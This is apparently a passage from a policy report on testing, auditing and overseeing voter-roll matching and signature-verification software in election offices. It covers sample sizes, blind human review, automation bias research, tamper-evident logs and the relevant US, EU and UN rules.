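In an acceptance test, a tool has to meet written limits on the office's own data before the office uses it. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

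1. Write down exactly what a flag claims. Reviewers can confirm or reject "this voter has moved out of the county," but not "this record is suspicious."
2. Run the tool on a copy of the local list, draw flagged records at random and have people find out the truth about each one. To see what the tool misses, add cases with known answers, such as 300 residents for whom the county has death certificates.
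3. Calculate error rates separately for groups that the tool may treat differently, such as older voters, naturalized citizens and people with two surnames.
4. Let the tool run through a normal election cycle without affecting any voter, then compare its flags with what happened.
5. Set the error limits before anyone sees the results, and say what happens if the tool exceeds them.
6. Repeat the test after every change to the software, the threshold or the data sources.

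North Carolina's signature pilot was a trial of the fourth kind, since its results could not affect any ballot. An office could test a list of suspected movers the same way, by making the list in the summer, storing it securely and counting how many people on it vote from their old addresses in November. Someone could still leak or misuse the thousands of names on the list, so few staff should have access to it.

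The sixth step matters even if the program's code stays the same. When the federal government connected SAVE to Social Security records in 2025, the new data introduced new errors. If staff keep a fixed set of old cases, they can run both versions on the same records and examine every answer that changed.

Nevada already requires part of this procedure for signature software. *County clerk to test accuracy of electronic devices used to verify signatures* (Nevada Revised Statutes, 2022) requires a clerk to test a device before each election to ensure that it applies the same standards a person would. A separate rule in the Nevada Administrative Code requires a test of the equipment that captures the signature images. Testing that equipment is sensible because some of North Carolina's failures came from scanning problems rather than handwriting.

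Federal guidelines are less specific. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission wants registration systems to apply "defined accuracy standards" to record matching and signature validation, but its draft sets no error limit. A program that got a third of its matches wrong could still meet it. The commission's *Voluntary Voter Registration Systems Pilot Program* (2026) has tested some systems, but taking part is not certification. According to the April announcement, a public report will come later. For now, a state that wants an enforceable limit has to put one in its own rules or contracts.

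### How many cases to check

The arithmetic is the same as in a ballot comparison audit. An office that finds no errors in 300 random cases can say with 95% confidence that the tool's error rate is below about 1%. More generally, the upper limit after an error-free sample is about 3 divided by the number of cases:

| Cases checked | Errors found | Error rate is probably below |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
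| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The sample has to come from the right population. Suppose an office picks 300 eligible voters from a roll of 5 million and the tool flags none of them. The false positive rate could still be close to 1%, in which case the tool would flag almost 50,000 eligible voters. If the office instead samples 300 of the tool's flags and finds no errors, fewer than about 1% of the flags are wrong.

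Small groups need their own samples. If only 30 of the 300 cases involve naturalized citizens, finding no errors among them shows only that the error rate for that group is probably below 10%. To get the same 1% limit for naturalized citizens, the office would have to check 300 of them.

Under the Nevada Administrative Code's *Requirements for daily audit of electronic device used to verify signatures* (2022), clerks must each day draw a random 1% of the signatures that the device accepted in the previous 24 hours. A bipartisan team reviews them by hand. If the team rejects even one, the clerk must stop using the device immediately, notify the state within 48 hours and work with the state on a solution.

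The rule sets the sample, the reviewers and the consequence in advance, but it is less likely to catch a problem in a small county. Suppose a team would reject one in every 200 signatures that the software accepts. In a county that accepts 20,000 a day, the team checks 200 and has a 63% chance of finding a problem that day. In a county that accepts 500, the team checks five and has a 2.5% chance. A minimum sample of 200 or 300 would protect voters in small counties better than a fixed percentage.

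The audit also covers only accepted signatures. A clerk worried about failing it could choose a stricter threshold, which would make the audit easier to pass but flag more genuine signatures for staff to review. An office can remove that incentive by auditing the flagged signatures too.

### Finding out whether a flag was right

To measure errors, reviewers need better evidence than the tool had. For a citizenship flag, that could be a passport or naturalization certificate. For a signature, it could be the voter's own answer about whether she signed. A second database is weak evidence if its information came from the one the tool used.

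Reviewers should judge each record without knowing whether the tool flagged it. *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) recommends that auditors read each paper ballot before they see the electronic record, because auditors who see the electronic record first are likely to agree with it. An election office could mix 300 flagged records with 300 unflagged ones, hide which are which, and give each record to two reviewers. If the two disagree and a third person cannot resolve the case, the office should record it as unresolved.

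People who do not reply make the result uncertain. Suppose an office writes to 300 flagged voters, 60 show that they are eligible, 60 confirm that they are not and 180 never answer. The same replies can support very different error rates:

| How the office treats the 180 | Error rate |
|---|---:|
| Counts them all as correct flags | 20% |
| Leaves them out | 50% |
| Counts them all as eligible voters | 80% |

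None of these is a good estimate. Leaving out the people who did not reply is accurate only if they resemble those who did, but someone who has moved may never get the letter, a noncitizen may be afraid to answer it, and an eligible voter may throw it away. The office can learn more by visiting or phoning a random 60 of the 180. If it reaches all 60 and 15 are eligible, then about 45 of the 180 are probably eligible. The estimated error rate is then 105 out of 300, or 35%.

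### Checking removals and rejected ballots

After an office starts using a tool, it can apply the same random checks to the tool's decisions. A risk-limiting audit samples only the ballots that officials counted, so finding wrongly removed voters or wrongly rejected envelopes requires a separate sample. Officials could freeze the month's list of proposed removals, draw names with a public random seed as tally auditors do, and investigate those names before any removal takes effect. They should check rejected mail ballots while voters still have time to correct the problems.

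A single sample of all removals could miss the most error-prone kind. Suppose a county plans 12,000 removals, 20 of them based on citizenship flags. A random sample of 300 would probably include at most one of those 20. The county should investigate all 20 and draw separate samples from larger categories such as moves and deaths.

If auditors check 300 of the 9,000 voters flagged as having moved and find three mistakes, the best estimate is that the full list contains about 90. Correcting only those three would leave the other wrongly flagged voters at risk of removal. The office should pause all 9,000 removals, find out what caused the three mistakes and search for other records with the same problem.

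Staff decisions need checking too. The Nevada Administrative Code requires city clerks to audit the employees who compare signatures, and to retrain or reassign anyone with an irregular acceptance or rejection rate. An unusual rate is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the employee is making mistakes. The employee may have received signatures that were harder to compare, or may be right when the others are too strict. Assigning envelopes at random evens out the difficulty, and rechecking a sample of decisions helps show whose judgments are correct.

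### What to record about each decision

A voter who contests a removal in November may be contesting a match that the software made in June. By then, the source database may have changed and the vendor may have updated the program. To reconstruct the decision, the office needs a log made at the time:

| What to log | What someone can check with it |
|---|---|
| Each input file and its date | Whether the information was out of date |
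| Software version, rules and threshold | Whether the same input gives the same result |
| Fields that agreed or differed, and the score | How strong the match was |
| Reviewer, time and decision | Whether someone approved hundreds of cases in an hour |
| Reason for the decision | Whether the law allows it |
| Notices sent and replies received | Whether the office treated silence as proof |
| Final outcome, including any reinstatement | How often the flags were wrong |

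The log has to include flags that staff rejected. If it contains only removals, nobody can calculate the tool's precision or tell whether reviewers ever disagree with it. Keeping copies of whole federal or commercial databases would create a privacy risk, so the office could save only the fields it used.

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's draft calls for systems to log the user's credentials for every process, show the history of each record and let staff accept or reject suspected duplicates. It also lets a jurisdiction require two people to authorize a change. But it does not require systems to record the score, the threshold or the reason for a match.

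Federal law requires election offices to keep list maintenance records for at least two years. That may not be long enough, because a voter suspected of moving can lose her registration more than three years after the office sends her a notice. An office should keep the evidence behind a notice until the removal has taken effect and the voter has had time to contest it.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

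An ordinary log is only as trustworthy as the people who can edit it. An administrator could cancel registrations in October, restore them in December and delete both log entries. Outsiders who buy copies of the voter file might catch such changes by comparing copies, but not if one copy was made before the cancellations and the next after the restorations.

Comparing copies is still useful for finding large changes. Royston, Greenberg and colleagues, in *Anomaly Detection and Automated Labeling for Voter Registration File Changes* (2021), look for changes that routine maintenance cannot explain. They cite earlier research in which a county registrar confirmed that the anomalies matched specific, infrequent maintenance work. A sudden spike in removals is therefore a reason to ask the election office what happened, but it does not prove an attack.

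Fábrega, Cable and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptographic Verifiability for Voter Registration Systems*, propose a stronger method called VRLog, which adds a public log to an office's existing database. It relies on hash functions, which turn any amount of data into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character in the data produces a different fingerprint. The system works as follows:

1. The office assigns each voter an identifier that looks random and does not reveal the voter's name.
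2. When someone adds, changes or cancels a registration, the software creates an entry with the time, the type of change and a digital signature linked to the employee or machine responsible. It encrypts the sensitive fields.
3. Every hour or day, the office adds the new entries to the log. It publishes a fingerprint of the whole log and a proof that the new version keeps everything in the old one.
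4. Outside auditors, such as parties or civic groups, check the proof.
5. A voter can ask for her full history, the keys to decrypt it and a proof that it matches the published fingerprints.

The voter can then see whether her record is correct and whether anyone has changed it, even if the change lasted only a few weeks. The public can see an unusually large batch of cancellations without learning whose they are. An organization that receives voter data, such as ERIC, can check that the office sent it the same records that voters can inspect. Officials can trace unauthorized changes and use the log to rebut false claims that someone tampered with the roll.

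The computing cost is low. Fábrega and colleagues ran their prototype on rented servers for about $160 a month, excluding storage. With 15 million records, proving that entries had only been added to the log took about 80 milliseconds. Those figures leave out the staff time needed to connect the log to an old registration system and to answer voters' questions. The log also grows with every change, and the researchers had not yet tried the prototype in an election office.

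VRLog makes changes detectable but does not prevent or reverse them. It also cannot show that the information in a record is true. If a clerk cancels a citizen's registration because of an outdated immigration file, the log will accurately record the mistaken cancellation. VRLog leaves space for local information, where an office could record the reason, software version and threshold to make the decision easier to investigate.

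The method depends on at least one honest auditor checking every update and on voters checking their own histories. Suppose 1% of voters check, and an attacker cancels 1,000 registrations at random. The chance that none of the affected voters checks is about 0.004%. If the attacker cancels 50, it is about 60%. An attacker could raise that chance by choosing people who rarely vote, since they are probably less likely to check. Random audits of removals would help protect these people because the audits do not rely on voters to notice.

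The commission's draft guidelines also call for cryptographic checks on all voter data, with immediate on-screen warnings if a check fails. These would help staff notice altered records, but the draft does not require any proof for voters or outside monitors to check.

### What an office can publish

Secrecy has two legitimate purposes: protecting voters' privacy and keeping people from evading a check. The second is a weak reason for secrecy in most list maintenance. A voter who has moved gains nothing from learning which fields the software compares, and a noncitizen cannot change a federal immigration file by reading the matching rules.

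Signature checks are different because a forger may be trying to pass them. Publishing the error rate or the general method gives a forger little help, but publishing voters' reference signatures would show a forger what to copy. A precise threshold would be useful mainly to someone who also had the software and a reference signature. The state could give the threshold to independent testers without publishing it, as long as the public could see the error rates it produces.

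The election office should also keep the test cases private, even from the vendor, which could otherwise tune its program to pass the test without making the program better. The office can still publish how it chose the cases and how the tool performed.

| Publish | Restrict |
|---|---|
| Data sources, their dates and the matching rules | Social Security numbers, full birth dates and immigration files |
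| The cost ratio and the limits for passing a test | Reference signatures and, where forgery is a risk, the exact threshold |
| Error rates by group, with sample sizes | The test cases |
| Numbers of flags, notices, removals and reinstatements | Confidential addresses |
| The method for drawing audit samples | Names of flagged people whom the office has not contacted |

Federal law lets the public inspect the list of people who received notices. An office therefore cannot promise to keep those names secret, which is another reason to check a flag before sending a notice.

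Readers can identify people from small counts even without names. Under the Nevada Administrative Code, the state combines a precinct's mail ballot results with its other votes if fewer than 10 people there voted by mail. It also leaves the protected addresses of people in its confidential address program off the statewide voter list. An office could use the same cutoff of 10 people when it publishes error rates by group. But merging small groups could hide a serious problem, so it would be better to combine data from several years or counties than to put 8 naturalized citizens in a category with 3,000 other voters.

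VRLog raises a similar issue. Each jurisdiction chooses which fields to encrypt, but the time and type of each change can still reveal information about a voter. If only one person in a small county registers on a given morning, a neighbor who knows this could find the matching entry and recognize later changes to the same record. Publishing updates daily instead of hourly would make this harder, but it would slightly delay warnings of problems.

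## Human review, legal limits and control over the tool

Good records can show that a clerk approved 300 removals in an hour, but the voters may already be off the roll by the time anyone reads them. The people responsible for SAVE, ELLY and West Bengal's mapping software all say that officials, not the software, make the final decision, but this protects voters only if the officials notice when the software has flagged someone wrongly.

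Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a program's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes people overlooking problems a system failed to flag and acting on its incorrect advice. An election worker could miss a forged signature because the software accepted it, or cancel a citizen's registration because the software flagged it.

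### How often people follow wrong advice

Comparing two faces is similar to comparing two signatures. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces, for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants decided whether each pair showed the same person, then saw the answer of a simulated face recognition program and could change their own. The researchers made the program wrong on six pairs and told everyone it was right 92.3% of the time.

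The program raised participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. When it was right, it led them to switch to the correct answer 1,513 times. In 138 of the 774 cases where it was wrong, they switched from a correct answer to its incorrect one. Participants who had been guessing switched far more often than those who had felt sure.

Even with this help, participants did worse than the program would have done alone, because they also rejected much of its good advice. A reviewer who sees only the two images the software compared may therefore add errors. Reviewers are more useful when they have information the software lacks, for example that the voter has had a stroke.

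Participants changed their answers more often when they had less time, but the experiment did not establish that having less time made them accept more of the program's errors. On the pairs the program got wrong, its advice cut participants' accuracy by 44% when they had two seconds to look and by 31% when they had ten. There were only two such pairs for each viewing time, so the difference could be due to chance.

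*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a larger experiment that tested whether professionals would resist a biased tool. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some worked alone, some had advice from a model that used gender and nationality, and some had advice from a model that ignored both. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned that the one using gender and nationality could lead them to discriminate.

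Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference summary that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Choosing at random between two applicants would match the advice about half the time, so the professionals were far from following it blindly. But the warning did not make people more likely to reject the biased advice. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

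Experienced staff may be less likely than volunteers to follow incorrect AI advice. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks similar to their usual work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 3.9% of cadets at the US Military Academy switched to incorrect AI advice in an identification task, compared with 9.0% of the general public.

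In North Carolina's signature pilot, election workers overruled nearly all of the software's failed matches, but they had every signature on file and no ballot was at stake. Clerks might overrule the software less often if they had only one image to check, a quota to meet and a supervisor pressing them to hurry.

Reviewers also tend to miss rare cases. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite an earlier experiment in which people missed 25% of mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatches, but nearly 50% when only 10% were. If 95% of the flags on a list of suspected movers are correct, reviewers may overlook the eligible voters on it just as easily.

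### What makes a review real

Reviewers need enough time for each case. An office can work out the largest batch of flags it should release:

Largest batch = reviewers × hours per day × days × 60 ÷ minutes per case

Five reviewers who each spend six hours a day on review can check 1,200 flags in ten days at 15 minutes per flag. If the tool produces 3,000 flags, the office should hold back 1,800 instead of cutting the time to six minutes per flag. It can estimate the time needed per flag by timing careful reviewers on a trial batch.

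Reviewers should also check each flag against at least one record that the tool did not use, such as the license files that cleared some of the flagged voters in Travis County, Texas. If no such record exists, the reviewer cannot confirm the flag, and the voter should stay on the roll.

Reviewers must be able to overrule the tool without extra work or risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people who checked suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when doing so took more effort.

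Office procedures can create the same problem. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a Dutch tool that advises caseworkers on benefits. According to the public register of algorithms, the caseworker has the final say. One study participant pointed out that the entry could not show working conditions, such as whether caseworkers were short of time or had to write a justification for quality inspectors whenever they disagreed with Avola.

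An election office can avoid this by requiring reviewers to give a written reason whether they confirm or reject a flag. If the reviewer does nothing, the voter should stay registered. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training staff on cases known to be wrong and ensuring that overruling a system does not harm anyone's career in an office that measures speed.

A second reviewer helps only if the two work separately. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, found that an earlier decision influenced 376 volunteers' judgments about faces whether they thought it came from a computer or a person. Suppose 200 eligible voters are on a list and each reviewer wrongly confirms 40% of them:

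| How the second reviewer works | Eligible voters both reviewers confirm for removal |
|---|---:|
| Alone, without seeing the first decision | 32 |
| After seeing the first decision, and agreeing with 90% of the mistakes | 72 |

The 32 assumes that the reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If both find the same cases hard, the number will be higher.

Election offices can mix some voters whom the tool did not flag into the cases that reviewers check. This makes errors less rare and shows how many the reviewers miss. For example, if 50 of 1,000 flags are wrong, adding 200 voters known to be eligible and presenting them as flags would raise the share of eligible voters from 5% to 21%. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 40 of the 200 added flags, they would probably also confirm about a fifth of the tool's real mistakes. Real mistakes may be harder to spot, so past flags that turned out to be wrong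 make better test cases. The registration system must block the removal of any added record.

Finally, the office should compare how often reviewers disagree with the tool and how often the tool is wrong. Suppose testing shows that 20% of flags are wrong, but reviewers reject only 3%. Even if every rejection is correct, reviewers are catching only 15% of the wrong flags.

### Who could misuse a tool

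All these measures assume that the office wants to find mistakes. Someone who wants a longer list of suspects can often get one without touching the program's code:

| Who | What they could do | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| An official with access to the settings | Loosen a match or tighten a signature threshold | Approval by two people from different parties, a freeze before the election |
| A superior or another agency | Demand a list of suspects and quick removals | A written request, no removal on a flag alone |
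| A vendor | Ship an update that changes the results | A repeat of the acceptance test before installation |
| An outsider | Flood the office with names | A check against the office's own records, limited batches |

Two-person approval should cover the threshold, the data sources and the groups of voters that the tool searches. The system should block any change to these settings until both people have signed in and approved it. Two-person approval will not help if both parties dislike the same voters, such as students who might disrupt local politics, so the office should also publish when and why it changes a setting.

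A freeze stops last-minute changes, such as the new lists that reached officers' phones in Uttar Pradesh about a week before the deadline for the draft roll. For voter removals, it could begin when the federal 90-day restriction does. For signature software, it could run from the day the first ballots go out until officials certify the result. If the office finds a fault during the freeze, it can switch the tool off and review cases by hand.

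The office can also require the tool to stop once it has flagged a set number of envelopes in a day. Suppose signature software normally flags 4% of 20,000 envelopes a day, or 800, as mismatches. If each envelope independently had a 4% chance of being flagged, the daily count would rarely exceed 880. A limit of 900 would stop the tool if an official tightened the matching threshold enough to flag 6%, or 1,200 a day. Real daily counts vary more than this, so the office should base the limit on its own past counts.

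A single countywide limit on flags can miss a targeted change. If someone tightened the signature-matching threshold only for a precinct with 500 envelopes, its flags might rise from 20 to 60 while the countywide total rose only from 800 to 840. Separate limits for precincts and age groups would expose the change. When a limit stops the tool, voters should stay on the roll and staff should check signatures by hand. Otherwise, someone could trigger a halt to delay the count.

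Pressure from higher authorities is harder to control with software settings. An office can require any request for a list to be in writing and to state its legal authority and selection criteria, and it can check the names against its own records before contacting anyone. But when the Justice Department suggested that California officials could be aiding a crime by counting certain ballots, internal approval rules offered them little protection. A state could shield officials from state penalties if they follow a written review procedure, but it could not protect them from a federal prosecutor. In California, the courts refused the department's request to set ballots aside.

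Vendors need limits too. International IDEA warns that commercial incentives and fast timelines often drive the offers election bodies receive, and that officials need to know how to assess those offers. A contract can ban remote updates, require the vendor to list every change and let the office restore the previous version. Before installing an urgent security fix during a freeze, staff should test it on old cases to confirm that it doesn't change any flags.

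Outsiders can overwhelm a careful office by sending more names than it can review. The office can apply the same batch formula and draw names at random, so that the sender can't decide which voters come first. Limits on mass challenges and a quick check of the office's own files further reduce the number of names to review.

Some abuse will get past all these controls, so voters need their own protection. No one should lose their registration because of a flag alone. The notice sent to a flagged voter should include which record caused the flag, what it appears to show, what would correct the problem, and the deadline. If the notice reads only "Our records indicate a problem with your registration," a voter whose file lists the wrong apartment can't tell what to fix.

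Reinstatement has to be quick because many people discover they were removed only when they try to vote. In Texas, voters removed because of a citizenship flag can show proof of citizenship at a polling place and be reinstated immediately. If the election office had no evidence beyond the flag, it should reinstate the voter based on a sworn statement and look for documents itself.

### What American law covers

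Federal certification of voting equipment does not cover most of these tools. The Help America Vote Act defines a voting system as the equipment used to define ballots, cast and count votes, report results and produce an audit trail. That definition includes scanners and adjudication software, but not voter registration databases or programs that only compare signatures on unopened envelopes. A county can therefore truthfully say that it uses a certified voting system even if nobody has certified the software it uses to decide whose ballots go into that system.

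The Election Assistance Commission's pilot and draft guidelines for registration systems only begin to close this gap. Both are voluntary, and the draft mentions signature validation but falls far short of certifying a commercial signature program.

Federal rules on government AI apply mainly to federal agencies. *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* (Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues, 2025) describes President Biden's 2023 order on responsible AI use, which President Trump repealed on January 20, 2025. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a replacement policy, memorandum M-25-21. It defines a system as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal.

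A federal tool that used machine learning to flag suspected noncitizens could meet that definition. But the memorandum does not bind a county that buys signature software, and it covers only AI. SAVE mostly looks people up in databases, so the government could argue that the policy does not apply to it, even if a wrong flag has serious consequences.

General state AI laws can leave similar gaps. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the sole intent of impairing someone's constitutional rights. An election office that carelessly removed citizens from the voter rolls, or that could point to another purpose for removing them, would probably not violate that provision.

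State election codes contain more useful limits, because they regulate decisions about voters. California's signature law, as amended in 2025, lets software accept a signature but leaves any rejection to two officials. Nevada requires clerks to stop using a signature device that fails its daily audit. A legislature could apply the same approach to voter rolls by letting matching tools suggest removals but not carry them out.

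Panditharatne and colleagues, writing for the Brennan Center, want Congress and the states to require audits of AI tools that identify potentially ineligible voters. They also propose error-rate monitoring and bias tests for voter-roll and signature tools, human review of AI-assisted decisions, a national system for reporting AI-related harms, and independent federal oversight of election vendors' security. Most of these measures would work equally well for database matching, and a law that applied only to AI would not cover many of the errors in Texas, Georgia and Wisconsin.

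### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. According to European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, companies can sell these systems in the EU only after a risk assessment. High-risk systems include those intended to influence how people vote or how an election or referendum turns out (European Union, 2024, Annex III). This category excludes tools whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as software that organizes a campaign's logistics.

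On a plain reading, this entry does not cover ordinary roll and signature tools. They can change an election's outcome by excluding voters, but their stated purpose is to check eligibility or identity. A matching program built specifically to remove one party's supporters would fit the description, but vendors are unlikely to advertise one that way. Signature software might also count as biometric, but Annex III's entry on biometric identification excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be.

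Purpose also matters in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May. datalawgy's summary, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, calls the intended purpose "determinative" and notes that a product must first meet the Act's definition of an AI system. A tool that simply matches names and birth dates may not meet that definition. The Commission says its examples are not exhaustive and may change, so it could still address election offices' tools more directly.

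The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the draft, adding a human reviewer would not take a tool out of the high-risk category, because human involvement does not change the tool's purpose. This rule is sensible for election software too, since a vendor could otherwise avoid testing by adding an "approve" button.

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on July 24, amended the Act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the regulation postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. Datalawgy gives August 2, 2030, as the final deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities use. For the next European elections after 2027, national election law and data protection law will probably matter more than these duties to a voter flagged by a matching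 tool.

### What the United Nations advises

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the UN's political affairs department published guidance for election authorities on June 29, 2026. UNDP says that poorly implemented or untrusted AI can threaten human rights, undermine political participation and reduce confidence in elections. It advises authorities to build political and public agreement before they adopt AI, especially for uses that affect rights or are highly autonomous. This includes consulting political parties, civil society, companies and the public about privacy, discrimination and the secrecy of the vote. UNDP considers sound data governance the foundation of this process.

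At the launch of the guidance, the UN's political affairs chief, DiCarlo, called it a resource for election authorities deciding "whether, where and how" to use AI. She also said that human oversight must remain essential (DiCarlo, 2026, *USG DiCarlo calls for responsible use of AI*).

UNDP tested a related training course in Amman in August with more than 20 staff of Jordan's election commission and officials from other countries in the region. UNDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Electoral Administration* (2026) describes how participants started with an institutional problem, asked whether AI was the right response, and worked out who should authorize a tool and what safeguards it needed before use. Their average self-assessed score rose from 60.6% to 82.6%, which suggests greater confidence but does not show whether they got better at spotting a wrong flag.

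Agreement between parties would have helped in West Bengal, where voters and opposition politicians learned about the discrepancy rules when officials were already applying them. But parties can agree on a bad tool even after consultation, so a commission should bring test results to the discussion, including error rates for the groups the tool is most likely to flag.

### The burden on small offices

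An election office with two employees cannot easily do all this. Suppose it serves 8,000 voters and receives 240 flags from the state, of which 200 are correct. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each takes 60 hours, possibly in the same month that the office has to prepare ballots. If both employees belong to the same party, the office can't arrange cross-party approval from its own staff. If the employees don't finish the review before the freeze, about 200 outdated entries stay on the roll through the election.

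Those entries are a problem because a handful of votes can decide a town council race, so even one ballot from an ineligible voter could matter.

However, the small office need not do most of the extra work itself. The state can test each tool once, publish the results, and supply a standard notice and log. Panditharatne and colleagues suggest that jurisdictions without enough resources form compacts with their neighbors. For example, two counties could share reviewers from different parties, who could meet by secure video before the busiest weeks.

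The checks can also vary with the action. Address corrections, confirmation letters and removals that voters request need only a quick look. Disputed removals need the full review, but they should be a small part of the work.

Leaving an outdated entry in place also rarely leads to an improper vote, as Iowa's duplicate registrations showed. But if staff approved all 240 flags to save time, each of the 40 eligible voters on the small office's list could lose a ballot.

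An office that still lacks the staff to review flags can postpone disputed removals until after the election and use the tool to find leads. Deciding whether someone may vote is both a legal determination and a mission-critical process, and the U.S. Election Assistance Commission similarly suggests that offices new to AI avoid using it for either and start with low-risk tasks.
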